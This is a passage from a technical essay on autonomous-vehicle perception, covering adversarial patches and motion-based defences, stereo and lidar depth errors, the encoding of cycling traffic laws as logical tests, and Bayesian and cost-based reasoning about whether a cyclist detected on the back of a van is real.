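Man and colleagues also tested a defence that looks for abnormal activity inside the neural network. It failed to detect ordinary photographs because they don't cause such activity. This is a reason to be careful with the large literature on optimised patterns, because a defence that works against them may not work against an advertisement.

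An attacker who knows about PercepGuard can design a pattern that also changes the shape of the bounding boxes. In tests on recorded traffic, the detection rate fell to 86 per cent for the largest patches. In a simulator, where the network also received the car's own speed and the other object's relative speed, the rate was 99 per cent. Speed can help because an object that stays in the middle of the picture while the car is travelling at 60 km/h is unlikely to be a pedestrian, whatever the shape of its box.

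A false alarm for one object in twenty would be far too many if each one made the car ignore a person. Man and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the anomaly to the planning software rather than making it ignore the object.

Later systems also correct the label. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines movement with size, surface texture, typical behaviour and relations between objects. It detected and corrected over 99 per cent of mislabelled objects, and the team also tested it on the road with a Tesla Model 3. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) describes a system that makes one prediction from appearance and another from motion. If they differ by more than a set amount, it uses the label from motion. It recovered the right label in 92.1 per cent of cases on one set of driving recordings, up from 86.5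 per cent, but only in 72.4 per cent when the attacker knew about the defence. An advertiser isn't trying to defeat the system, so 92.1 per cent is the better guide for the van. That still leaves about one label in thirteen wrong, which is a lot for a system that overrides the detector.

Two other recent ideas look less useful for photographs. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) validates an object by estimating its components, but a good photograph of a cyclist has all the right parts. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes comparing an object detector with a second network that traces objects' outlines in the same image, but both networks could easily accept the same photograph.

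As Reifschneider (2026) points out in *When appearance and motion disagree*, PercepGuard also has the weakness of measuring an object's movement with the same camera that may have been fooled. Reifschneider adapted the idea to harbours, where a hostile boat may be disguised as a harmless one, and proposed measuring movement with radar. In simulated direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots by boats that looked like pleasure craft, checking how fast the boat was closing in caught 94 to 95 per cent, while checking speed alone caught 12 per cent. The combined checks also flagged 12.3 per cent of genuine pleasure craft. The tracks came from ships' transponders, so the results don't include radar errors.

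Relying on one camera is a realistic concern. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern whose appearance changes with the viewing angle. As the car approached, the detector's estimate of the object's position drifted by 0.31, then 0.63, then 0.91 metres. The tracker turned this drift into smooth movement towards the car's path, and the driving software braked hard.

### When the measurements are wrong or too coarse

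Cars without lidar often estimate depth with two cameras side by side. A point at distance Z appears shifted between the two images by fB/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. To find this shift, the software looks for the patch in the second image that best matches a patch in the first. As *DepthVanish* (2025) explains, several shifts match almost equally well when a pattern repeats, so the software can choose the wrong one.

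Suppose the back of the van has vertical stripes 10 centimetres apart, the cameras are 30 centimetres apart, and the van is 12.5 metres away. If the software matches each stripe in one image with the neighbouring stripe in the other, it will place the surface at either 12.5 × 30/40 = 9.4 metres or 12.5 × 30/20 = 18.8 metres. With the first error, something appears to stand about three metres in front of the flat door, so a flatness test would support the wrong label.

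University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that when Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, part of it appeared close enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Rampazzi says this can also happen by accident, for example with the stripes of a fence.

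The university's announcement gives no error rates, and repeated patterns don't always cause a mistake. In one *DepthVanish* test, a patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7 metres away, and the system estimated 7.1 metres. To defend conventional algorithms, the Florida team changed the software to detect repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong depth. For AI systems, the team modified the models themselves instead of just adding training examples.

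Damage to a camera can have a similar effect. In an experiment in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratch on one lens of a commercial stereo camera produced a streak of light, and the camera reported a surface about 2 metres away where the real one was 21 metres away. The error occurred even though the other lens was clean.

Lidar makes different mistakes. For example, a mirror can reflect the laser and make an object appear where there is none. *MirrorGuard* (2026) reports 216 real scans with such a phantom. One detector labelled it a car in 13 of them and another in 4. The highest score for these false cars was 0.705, about the same as the median for real objects. A filter designed for the purpose removed the false cars and kept 3,275 of the 3,296 real objects.

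Distance is the more common problem. The lidar that Geissler and colleagues simulated has 16 beams spread over 28 degrees, and each beam takes 720 measurements per rotation. At 10 metres, about 35 of its points would land on a cyclist 1.7 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide. At 25 metres, only about six would, which is too few to tell reliably whether the object is flat. Robotaxis use much denser lidars, but the number of points on an object still falls roughly with the square of the distance.

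Stereo cameras have the same difficulty. With the 30-centimetre spacing and the focal length implied by the EuroCity Persons footage, if a rider's back is half a metre closer to the cameras than a van, their shifts between the left and right images differ by 2.3 pixels at 10 metres, but by less than 0.4 pixels at 25 metres. A car doing 100 km/h covers 25 metres in under a second, so it must decide whether to brake long before either sensor can show that the cyclist is flat. Applying the rule that bans bicycles from motorways requires only the label and the type of road, so the system can question the label as soon as the camera detects a cyclist.

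## Writing traffic law in a form that can test a detection

To turn a sentence of law into a test, a developer breaks it into predicates, which are statements about particular objects that can be true or false, such as "x is a cyclist", "r is a motorway" or "x is holding on to a van". A cyclist knows whether these are true, but software that checks a detection has to work it out from measurements, a map and a label that may be wrong. The test's reliability depends on that evidence.

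### Three rules about cyclists

The Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* is a treaty that sets common rules for its member countries. Article 25 bans cycles from motorways, along with pedestrians, animals and any mopeds that a country doesn't treat as motorcycles. The ban also covers other roads reserved for motor vehicles, if they are signposted as such and have no access to properties alongside.

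Article 27 forbids cyclists "to allow themselves to be towed by another vehicle". Similarly, under rule 68 of Britain's Highway Code, cyclists must not "hold onto a moving vehicle or trailer".

The rules on position are looser. Article 10 of the Convention requires drivers to keep near the edge of the carriageway "to the extent permitted by circumstances", and Article 27 lets countries allow cyclists to ride two or more abreast. In Britain, rule 66 allows two abreast. Rule 72 recommends riding in the centre of the lane on quiet roads, in slow traffic, and before junctions or narrow stretches where overtaking would be unsafe. On busy roads with faster traffic, it advises cyclists to keep at least half a metre from the kerb and let vehicles overtake where it is safe.

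In the Highway Code, "MUST" and "MUST NOT" mark legal requirements, while "should" marks advice. Sartor and Wyner point out in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* that breaking the advice isn't an offence in itself, but a court may take it into account. The rule on holding on to vehicles is a legal requirement, while the rules on lane position and riding abreast are advice.

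### From a sentence to a test

With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the motorway ban becomes:

violation(x) if cyclist(x) ∧ on(x, r) ∧ motorway(r) ∧ ¬exception(x)

The detector supplies the first predicate by labeling the object. The test treats this label as provisionally true and derives its consequences. The second predicate requires the object's position and a map, and the third requires the type of road, which comes from the map or from signs.

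This rule tolerates fairly large errors in distance. Suppose the van is 12.5 metres ahead and a single camera places the cyclist pictured on it at 25 metres. If the van is in the same lane, both positions are on the motorway and the rule gives the same result. But if the van is one lane over, about 3.5 metres to the side, doubling the distance doubles the sideways offset to 7 metres, which may be on the hard shoulder or beyond it. Height matters too, because on a flat map a cyclist crossing a bridge over the motorway has the same position as one riding on the motorway.

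Some exceptions to the ban on bicycles on motorways come from the law, as when police close a motorway for a cycle race. Others come from the meaning of the law's words. A bicycle on a rack behind a car is on the motorway, but nobody is riding it, so it isn't using the road in the sense of the ban. A detector with a single label for bicycles and their riders could report a violation every time a car carries a bicycle on a rack.

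The ban on holding on to vehicles needs a second object, v:

violation(x) if cyclist(x) ∧ motor_vehicle(v) ∧ moving(v) ∧ holds(x, v) ∧ ¬exception(x)

Ordinary detectors don't report that one object is holding another, so the developer has to define "holds" in terms of what the car can measure. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, call this grounding a predicate in sensor data. They define "stop" as a speed of no more than 0.1 metres per second in either direction, and "in front" as within 1 metre and in the same lane. Similarly, "holds" could mean that the cyclist stays within a metre of the van and matches its speed for three seconds.

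Such definitions rarely fit the law exactly. A cyclist who rides close behind a van to get out of the wind meets this definition without touching the van. The Highway Code only advises against that, so the program would treat ignoring advice as breaking the law. The test is also more sensitive to distance than the test for the motorway ban. If the camera places the pictured cyclist 12.5 metres beyond the van, "holds" is false and the program finds no violation.

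The motion test from the previous section can't tell a picture from a person the van is pulling. When the distance is right, the towing rule makes the second explanation less likely. But the rule doesn't provide a second measurement, so a program that treated the steady spacing and the broken towing rule as independent evidence would be counting the same observation twice.

The position rule is the least useful of the three. Its main predicate is whether circumstances allow the cyclist to keep to the edge, which depends on potholes, parked cars, the speed of other traffic and where the cyclist intends to turn. In Britain, the cyclists on the van could appear in the middle of a lane, two abreast, without breaking any rule.

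*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) describes a wider form of this problem. Rules for manufacturers are usually precise enough to translate into logic fairly directly, but rules for drivers often use vague terms such as "reasonable care and attention" to cover situations that nobody foresaw. Applying these rules takes knowledge of the social world as well as the physical one. A rule that bans one class of road user from one type of road is unusually easy to translate.

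### When a predicate is unknown

A map may not give the type of a new road, and a lorry may hide the space between a cyclist and a van. A program can handle such gaps by using a third value, "unknown", alongside true and false. A test made of conditions joined by "and" is false if any condition is false, true if all are true, and otherwise unknown. The motorway test, for example, requires that the object is on the road and that the road is a motorway. If the car has located the object on a path beside the road, the test is false even if the type of road is unknown. If the object is on the road but the map doesn't show whether the road is a motorway, the result is unknown and gives no reason to doubt the label.

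Exceptions need different treatment because a car can almost never rule out every one. If an unknown exception made the whole result unknown, the test would hardly ever find a violation. The usual solution is to assume that there is no exception unless there is evidence of one. Prolog, a logic programming language, similarly treats anything it can't prove as false by default. But under this assumption, a car that misses the police motorcycle ahead of a cycle race will wrongly suspect that it has misidentified the riders.

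Applying the same assumption to every predicate can turn missing data into false violations. In a country where cyclists must use the cycle lane if there is one, the condition for a violation might be "x is a cyclist, road r has a cycle lane, and x is not in it". If the car can't measure the rider's position precisely enough to tell whether they are in the lane, Prolog's assumption makes "not in it" true, and a cyclist who is in the lane appears to break the law. That predicate should stay unknown until the car has a better measurement.

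### Why default rules fit the law better

A strict version of the motorway ban would be "no cyclist is ever on a motorway". From this rule, a system would conclude with certainty that anything on a motorway isn't a cyclist, even if it is a real cyclist who has taken a wrong turning. A default rule allows for known exceptions and leaves room for unknown ones.

Manas and Paschke distinguish exceptions, where a rule doesn't apply or another rule overrides it, from violations, where somebody breaks a rule that applies. A default rule handles exceptions, but somebody can still violate it, so a broken rule is only a reason to doubt the label.

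*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) includes a similar distinction in a traffic simulation. A monitor works like a roadside camera and records any vehicle that goes through a red light as a potential violation. A second program then checks whether the vehicle had permission, and classes the violation as mitigated for an ambulance and punishable for an ordinary car. A program that checks detections must also consider the possibility that there was no such vehicle.

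One of two common ways to write the exceptions is to put them inside the rule, as Manas and Paschke do. They use metric temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic and can express conditions such as "within three seconds". Their version of the German red-light rule requires the car to have stopped at the line whenever it is at an intersection and the light is red. The same rule allows the car to cross the line if a priority vehicle, such as an ambulance, is behind it.

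The details are easy to get wrong. Because "in front" means within a metre, a car that legally stops a metre and a half short of the line could fail the test. The printed definition of "in front" also doesn't check which of the two objects is ahead. For brevity, the researchers left out the condition that the priority vehicle has its blue light or siren on.

Manas and Paschke tested this exception and a second one, stopping for a pedestrian on a crossing when the car's light is green. For each, they used one simulated scenario in which the car behaved correctly and one they had altered so that it didn't. Evaluating a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 75 metres. They accept that this may be too slow for use while driving, and suggest running the check only when something relevant is present, such as a priority vehicle or a pedestrian.

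The other way is to keep exceptions outside the rule. Sartor and Wyner write parts of the Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program translates into Prolog. Rule 171 covers junctions with a stop sign and a solid white line. In their version, a vehicle must wait behind that line, provided that "it is not the case that there is an exception for the vehicle". Separate sentences define the exceptions, beginning with emergency vehicles. A developer can add another exception without changing the original rule.

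This suits traffic law because, as Sartor and Wyner acknowledge, nobody can list every exception in advance. They therefore let a vehicle supply a justification while driving, such as taking a patient to hospital. That works when a car is checking its own actions, but it has no access to a stranger's reason for cycling on a motorway. A check on detections has to rely on visible signs of an exception, such as cones, flashing lights or a crowd of other riders.

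Readable rules can also lose conditions in translation. Rule 170 advises drivers to give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road that the driver is turning into or out of. The Logical English version requires only that the vehicle is at a junction and a pedestrian is crossing or waiting. The Prolog code generated from it doesn't check that whoever is crossing is a pedestrian. This may do little harm in a demonstration where only pedestrians cross, but a test of labels would need that condition most.

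All of these systems check what a vehicle does and take the description of the scene as given. Manas and Paschke assume that their program has detected exceptional situations correctly, and Sartor and Wyner assume that the sensor output can be trusted. To test a detection, a developer can keep the same logic but must treat the object's label as a hypothesis.

### Extracting rules from manuals and statutes

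Writing rules by hand takes knowledge of both law and logic, so researchers have tried to automate some of the work. In *Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules*, Ortiz Barbosa, Gilpin and Cardenas obtained 709 rules from driving manuals for 13 American and three Australian states. They wanted rules that could help reveal attacks on self-driving cars as well as ordinary mistakes.

The program converts each manual to plain text, splits it into sentences and keeps those that contain "if", "then" or "because". A later version also looks for terms such as "crosswalk" and "stop line". The program divides each sentence into a condition and a consequence, then reduces each to a subject, verb and object. For example, a warning about blocking an intersection becomes "if (self, block, intersection), then (self, get, ticket)".

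Only about 170 of the rules were correct as extracted. The researchers repaired the rest by comparing each one with its original sentence. Some errors came from the conversion to text, which turned "flashing" into "fl ashing" and produced a rule about "ashing". Other errors changed a rule's meaning. One manual tells drivers who are in an intersection when they see an emergency vehicle to continue through it. The program left out the emergency vehicle, so the extracted rule was that drivers in an intersection should continue through it.

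The program also missed rules that the manuals present as diagrams, boxes or lists. In Ohio's manual, one sentence begins "Drive on the right half of the roadway except:" and continues with a list of five cases. The program couldn't process this format, which is a serious weakness because default rules depend on such lists of exceptions. The researchers checked the extracted sentences but didn't read the manuals in full, so they don't know what share of the rules the program found.

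The rules' content also limits their use for checking detections. Driving manuals mostly tell drivers what to do, and when a sentence has no subject, the program inserts "self", meaning the self-driving car. Only 49 of the rules concern the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, and the researchers describe that category as covering how vehicles interact with them. A rule that drivers must give way to cyclists doesn't help decide whether something is a cyclist. The cyclists' chapter of the Highway Code is more useful for this than a much longer manual for motorists.

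Language models can process lists and awkward sentences that a keyword search can't, but they make other mistakes. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and used a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify which of 227 traffic-scene features each provision involved. Without further training, the model found nearly all the right features, but about four in five of the features it listed were wrong. For example, it often linked provisions that mentioned traffic lights to intersections or crosswalks, because they usually occur together.

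The researchers then trained a short sequence of numbers for each feature and added it to the model's input when asking about that feature. This raised the share of correct answers from 19 to 76 per cent, while the model still found 95 per cent of the right features. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the two measures, rose from 0.304 to 0.804.

Their system finds the law for a scene by selecting the provisions whose conditions all appear in the scene's description. The language model then sorts the requirements into duties and prohibitions. The team compared the results with human-written answers for 896 combinations of features. Word-matching scores were 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions, about twice those of the best alternatives. But two requirements that differ only in the speed limit share nearly all their words, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the law is right.

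Jian and colleagues also used the system to monitor 20 automated vehicles at a competition on real roads. More than half failed to give way, and 85 per cent crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's results. However, the other road users were virtual and the monitor received their movements directly, so the test didn't show what would happen if a detector mislabelled one of them.

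### Distinctions that the detector doesn't make

Even a perfect translation of the law can't test a detection if its categories don't match the detector's labels. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) identifies the classes of object a car must recognise to obey Germany's road traffic regulations.

The researchers listed everything the regulations require of a driver and noted which objects each requirement involves. They merged kinds of object that had the same requirements, so trees and walls could share a legal category despite looking nothing alike. They then arranged the categories in a tree, where each category has all the requirements of the one above it, plus others. If a category could go in more than one place, they put it under the category whose requirements carry the heaviest penalty for a breach.

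This gave 39 legal categories. Mori and colleagues then added others to reflect the danger of a collision and to make objects easier for people and software to recognise, and ended with 49 legal and safety categories and 100 perceptual ones. Of the driving datasets they considered, nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings, has the most classes for object detection, with 23. Mapillary Vistas, which assigns a class to each pixel, has 66. The researchers found limited agreement between these classes and their own, even though they had left out the different kinds of traffic sign.

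About half of the legal categories are things a car can't collide with, including places such as motorways and built-up areas. A detector that draws boxes around objects has no natural way to report these places, so this information has to come from a map or another part of the perception software.

A traffic rule can't test a distinction that the detector doesn't make. Autoware's twelve labels include bicycle, motorcycle and pedestrian, but not moped, emergency vehicle or person pushing a bicycle. Under the Highway Code, cyclists must not ride on the pavement, and they should get off and wheel their bicycles over a zebra crossing. If a detector labels a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, checking either rule will flag a violation by someone who is doing what the Code recommends.

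One solution is to use a rule only if it holds for everything the label might cover. The motorway ban mostly meets this condition because it applies to cyclists, pedestrians and many mopeds, so confusing one with another often doesn't change whether the ban applies. The pavement rule fails because it depends on whether someone is riding the bicycle or pushing it. Developers could add more labels, but each one needs training examples and can introduce new errors.

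### Different countries and dates

Mori and colleagues analysed the law of only one country and don't know how far their categories would apply to others. The Convention leaves many choices to its members, including whether the motorway ban covers slip roads, whether cyclists may ride abreast, and whether cyclists must use a cycle lane where there is one. A picture of a cyclist on a van in the main lane, if mistaken for a real cyclist, would therefore appear to break a rule in some countries but not in Britain, where cyclists don't have to use cycle lanes. The legal meaning of "cycle" can also vary, because the treaty text published by the United Nations allows countries to treat mopeds as cycles.

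A traffic rule applied in the wrong place can give the opposite of the correct result. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues found that slow vehicles should move to the left in Western Australia but stay out of the left lane in California. A check that used the Californian rule in Perth would flag slow riders who were correctly keeping left. Rules can also vary within a country. Cycling UK's *Changes to the Highway Code* explains that the Code applies in England, Scotland and Wales, while Northern Ireland has its own.

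The law also changes over time. road.cc quotes an earlier version of rule 66, which advised cyclists never to ride more than two abreast and to ride in single file on narrow or busy roads. Since January 2022, the rule has noted that riding two abreast can be safer. The same revision changed at least ten of the 24 numbered rules for cyclists, according to the Department for Transport's *Alteration to The Highway Code*. It removed a reason for a program based on the old text to doubt correct detections of cyclists riding two abreast on a busy road.

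Each rule therefore needs a place and a period of validity, as well as its predicates and exceptions. Sartor and Wyner's system is designed to let a vehicle switch rule sets when it enters another country. Jian and colleagues attached legal requirements to maps of more than 1,500 kilometres of road in nine areas of the United States and China where robotaxis operate. A developer who needs one check for many countries could start with the bans on cycling on motorways and on cyclists being towed, which the Convention imposes on all its members, and then add the rules on cycle lanes and riding abreast country by country.

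## From a broken rule to a doubted label

When a detected cyclist appears to break a traffic rule, the program lowers its confidence in the "cyclist" label. The size of the reduction depends on how often real cyclists break the rule and how often pictures of cyclists appear to break it.

There seems to be no published experiment that applies traffic rules to the van image from MIT Technology Review. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reviews work on legal and logical rules in self-driving software, but the perception research it describes covers altered road signs and missed objects, not pictures on vehicles. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar approach, but it uses a language model to check whether an object could lead the car itself to break a rule. The frequencies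 and costs in the example below are therefore illustrative.

### The van on the motorway

Let R be the hypothesis that the detection is a real cyclist, and D the hypothesis that it is a depiction on the back of a vehicle. The odds of R against D are P(R)/P(D). Given some evidence E, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

P(R | E) / P(D | E) = P(R) / P(D) × P(E | R) / P(E | D)

P(E | R) is the probability of the evidence if the cyclist is real, and P(E | D) is its probability if the cyclist is a picture. Their ratio is called the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) notes that people who disagree about how probable a hypothesis is can still agree on how well it predicts the data. Similarly, a developer can estimate how often cyclists ride on motorways without knowing how often the detector is wrong.

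Suppose the detector reports a cyclist with high confidence, and 99 out of 100 such detections are real, so the starting odds are 99 to 1. Suppose also that 1 in 10,000 of the real cyclists that cars detect is on a motorway, compared with 3 in 10 pictures of cyclists, because the vans that carry them often use motorways. For a detection on a motorway, the likelihood ratio is then 0.0001/0.3, or 1 in 3,000. The odds fall to 99/3,000 = 0.033, which is a probability of 0.033/1.033, or 3.2 per cent, that the cyclist is real.

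This result depends heavily on the guess about what share of real cyclists are on a motorway. The probability is 25 per cent if the share is 1 in 1,000, but 0.3 per cent if it is 1 in 100,000.

The calculation also leaves out other things that a detector can mislabel as a cyclist, most importantly motorcyclists, who are allowed on the motorway. Suppose that for every 99 real cyclists and one depiction, the detector also labels one motorcyclist as a cyclist, and that 3 in 10 motorcyclists are on motorways. The probability of a real cyclist is then only 1.6 per cent, but the probability of a real rider of either kind is about 51 per cent. A program that deleted the object because it probably wasn't a cyclist would delete a real rider about half the time. Ruling out one explanation supports another only if the calculation includes all the credible ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's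 *Inductive Logic* builds this condition into its general principle of evidence.

### Where the frequencies could come from

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a formula for correcting a classifier's probabilities when one class becomes more or less common. The formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds as above, and it assumes that the members of each class look the same as before. Here, that means cyclists and pictures each look the same on motorways as they do elsewhere. If so, instead of using the separate frequencies, a company could count how many of its confident cyclist detections on motorways are real.

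But these events are rare. If 1 in 10,000 cyclists is on a motorway, a fleet would have to record about 100,000 real cyclists to expect ten there, and somebody would have to check which detections were real. *Information Maps* (2013) describes a more detailed version for roadside sensors at a junction. A map stores the prior probability of each class of road user at each position, and the probabilities at any one position add up to one. This should work well where thousands of people pass every day. On a motorway, most positions would have no recorded cyclists, and a prior of zero would rule out a real cyclist however good the other evidence was. A developer would have to replace the zeros with small positive numbers.

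*Reducing the False Positive Rate Using Bayesian Inference in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Melotti, Bastos and colleagues, 2023) also relies on data, using histograms for the priors and smoothed distributions for the likelihoods. It applies the method to cars, cyclists and pedestrians in KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings.

Learning from data may not work for the van, though. *Contextual Object Detection with a Few Relevant Neighbors* (2017) reports that it is generally difficult to learn that one object makes another less likely, and virtually impossible to learn this well enough to improve the detector when the context and the detector strongly disagree. A confident detection of a cyclist on a motorway is such a disagreement. Developers would probably have to set the frequency by hand, using the law and whatever traffic counts exist, and allow for being wrong by a factor of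 ten.

### The same van in town

On a city street, cyclists and vans are both lawful and common in the lane. The likelihood ratio for the location is about 1, so the location rule leaves the odds at 99 to 1.

The ban on being towed can still help. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 real cyclists keep no gap from a moving van, because they are holding on to it or riding very close behind. Suppose also that 95 in 100 depictions of cyclists show no gap, and that tracking errors account for the other five. If no gap is detected, the odds that the cyclist is real fall from 99 to 99 × 0.001/0.95 = 0.104, a probability of 9.4 per cent.

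| Evidence | Frequency among real cyclists | Frequency among depictions | Odds that the cyclist is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident detection only | – | – | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| On a motorway | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10 | 0.033 to 1 | 3.2% |
| In a city lane | about the same as for depictions | about the same as for real cyclists | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| No gap from a moving van in town | 1 in 1,000 | 95 in 100 | 0.104 to 1 | 9.4% |

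### Counting the same evidence twice

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, likelihoods multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis. If the van is on a motorway and the cyclist keeps no gap from it, and these two observations are independent in that sense, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives odds of 99 × 1/3,000 × 1/950, or about 1 to 29,000.

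These violations aren't independent. Hardly anyone can cycle at motorway speed unaided, so holding on to a vehicle is one of the few ways a real cyclist could stay in a lane of fast traffic. Suppose 1 in 10 real cyclists on motorways do this. The likelihood ratio for keeping no gap is then 0.1/0.95 instead of 0.001/0.95, and the probability that the cyclist is real is 0.35 per cent, about a hundred times what simple multiplication gives.

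Consecutive frames create a similar problem. A van that is on a motorway in one frame is still there in the next, so the second frame adds almost no evidence. A program that applied the motorway ratio to both frames would lower the odds from 0.033 to 0.000011 in a fraction of a second. Geissler and colleagues encountered this dependence in their plausibility scores, because a track with a low score at one moment usually has a low score at the next. They averaged the scores over five-second intervals, long enough for the traffic to change, and treated each interval as roughly independent.

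The van also has several cyclists pictured on it. If one is a picture, the others almost certainly are too, so they don't provide separate evidence. Real cyclists also ride in groups. Kimbrell and colleagues argue that when many vehicles cross a junction together, they are probably not all breaking the law, so the light for the cross traffic must be red. By the same reasoning, ten cyclists on a motorway are less likely than one to have taken a wrong turning, and a race on a closed road becomes a serious possibility. Multiplying by the motorway ratio once for each cyclist would make a real race look almost impossible.

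The detector's score may already include some of the evidence from the road type. A neural network trained on street footage can learn that cyclists rarely appear beside crash barriers and blue motorway signs. If it therefore gives cyclists on motorways lower scores, applying the motorway ratio afterwards counts the road type twice.

Elkan discusses the general problem for naive Bayes classifiers, which assume that features are independent within each class. Their probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, but tend to rank examples in the right order. Elkan suggests choosing the decision threshold by experiment instead of trusting the probabilities. That is hard for cyclists on motorways, because an experiment would need many real examples.

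### Acting on a small probability

If the chance of a real cyclist is 3.2 per cent, the label is probably wrong, but the car should not necessarily ignore it. Elkan shows that acting as if one class is true can be the best choice even when another is more probable. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Let p be the probability that the cyclist is real, C_false the cost of reacting to a picture, and C_miss the cost of ignoring a real cyclist. For simplicity, suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Reacting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and ignoring the cyclist has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The car should therefore act as if the cyclist is real when

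p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. The results of 3.2 per cent on the motorway and 9.4 per cent in town are both far above it, so neither justifies deleting the detection. Deletion would make sense only if a miss were less than about 30 times as bad as a false alarm on the motorway, or less than about 10 times as bad in town. Those ratios are hard to defend when a miss can kill somebody, as in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

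The more careful estimate for a cyclist who is on a motorway and keeps no gap from the van is 0.35 per cent, which is still above the threshold. Simple multiplication, which wrongly assumes independence, gives 0.0035 per cent, so a program that used it would delete the cyclist.

The result also depends on the detector's confidence. Suppose the detector gives a cyclist on the motorway a probability of only 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The motorway ratio reduces the probability to 0.05 per cent, which is below the threshold. But a real rider at dusk, half hidden by a crash barrier, could easily get such a score, and is in great danger. A developer could limit how much any behavioural rule can change the odds. If the limit were a factor of 100, this rider would keep a probability of 1.5 per cent. Such a limit is also reasonable because nobody knows a frequency like 1 in 10,000 very accurately.

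All of this assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 60 per cent of the detections with a score of 0.6 are correct. According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the cost-based threshold requires calibrated scores and plentiful, representative data. A detector's raw scores may not be calibrated.

### Why keeping the detection costs little

A single threshold is too simple, because the harm from a false alarm depends on how the car responds. Unnecessary hard braking on a motorway can cause a crash, as it did in Hubei. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary emergency stop, the car should make an emergency stop only when the probability that the object is real exceeds 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. The pictured cyclist on the motorway falls below that threshold. Leaving a little more room does almost no harm, so its threshold is much lower.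 The car can therefore keep the detection and respond gently.

The car also has to follow the van at a safe distance in any case. At 100 km/h, a two-second gap is about 56 metres. The pictured cyclist is at the same distance and moving at the same speed, so the car already has enough room to respond safely to most of what the cyclist might do if real.

The main exception is a fall. A van can't stop instantly, but a person who lets go of one might end up lying in the road. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road. From 100 km/h it needs about 69 metres to stop, 13 more than a two-second gap provides, so it would need a gap of two and a half seconds. From 50 km/h it needs about 21 metres, and a two-second gap provides 28. Treating the pictured cyclist as real therefore adds about half a second to the following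 distance on the motorway and nothing in town.

That is true only if the planning software responds in proportion. Autoware's optional stopping module, for example, would be an excessive response to a cyclist who is moving along with a van. The distance estimate also matters. If a single-camera system treats a rider pictured at twice life size as normal size, it will place the rider 28 metres ahead instead of 56, and the car may brake even though the gap is already large enough.

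### What the check can do with its result

The most drastic option is to delete the object. Gies, Posselt and colleagues (2020), in *Extended Existence Probability Using Digital Maps for Object Verification*, tested this on recordings from real roads in and around Ulm, Germany, using maps rather than traffic rules. Glass facades reflect lidar, so false objects often appeared inside buildings. In the simplest version of the method, each track gets a score of

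(1 − B + A) / 2

where B is the probability that the track is inside a building, and A is the average of four measures: whether the track is on the road, near the road, well positioned in a lane and aligned with it. The program deletes tracks that score below 0.35. A track with no evidence for or against it scores 0.5 and survives, so being far from a road is never enough for deletion. B must be above 0.3.

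The researchers compared this with a threshold on the tracker's own existence probability. Recall, the share of real tracks that the program kept, was about 10 per cent higher than with the threshold in both the city and a rural suburb. Precision, the share of kept tracks that were real, was 6 per cent higher in the city but only about 2 per cent higher in the suburb, which had fewer buildings. They also tried limits on how each class of object can move, but the limits were hard to set correctly and brought no significant improvement.

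Deletion is fairly safe in this case because the car isn't going to drive through a building, but Gies and colleagues still recommend choosing the threshold mainly to avoid losing real objects. Deleting an object in the lane ahead would be much riskier. Their method would also tend to confirm the pictured cyclist, who is outside any building, on the road and in a lane. They leave bicycle lanes and crosswalks to future work.

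A program can instead change the label and keep the object. Kimbrell and colleagues do something similar with traffic lights, using the rules to override the detector when the two disagree about the colour. A new label is useful only if the car should behave differently because of it. Mori and colleagues offer one way to decide this, by grouping objects according to what the law requires of the car. Relabelling the cyclist as part of the van would stop Autoware from predicting that a rider will cross at the next crosswalk. But if the cyclist is real, the car would also stop taking the extra care that cyclists need. Even the label "unknown", which sounds cautious, can make the car less careful, because Autoware's stopping module ignores unknown objects by default.

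Lowering the confidence can have the same effect as deleting the object. If the check passes on a probability of 3.2 per cent for the cyclist, a later module that discards everything below 35 per cent will remove it. Autoware has a separate probability that the object exists, so the check can avoid this by leaving that probability high and lowering only the probability of "cyclist".

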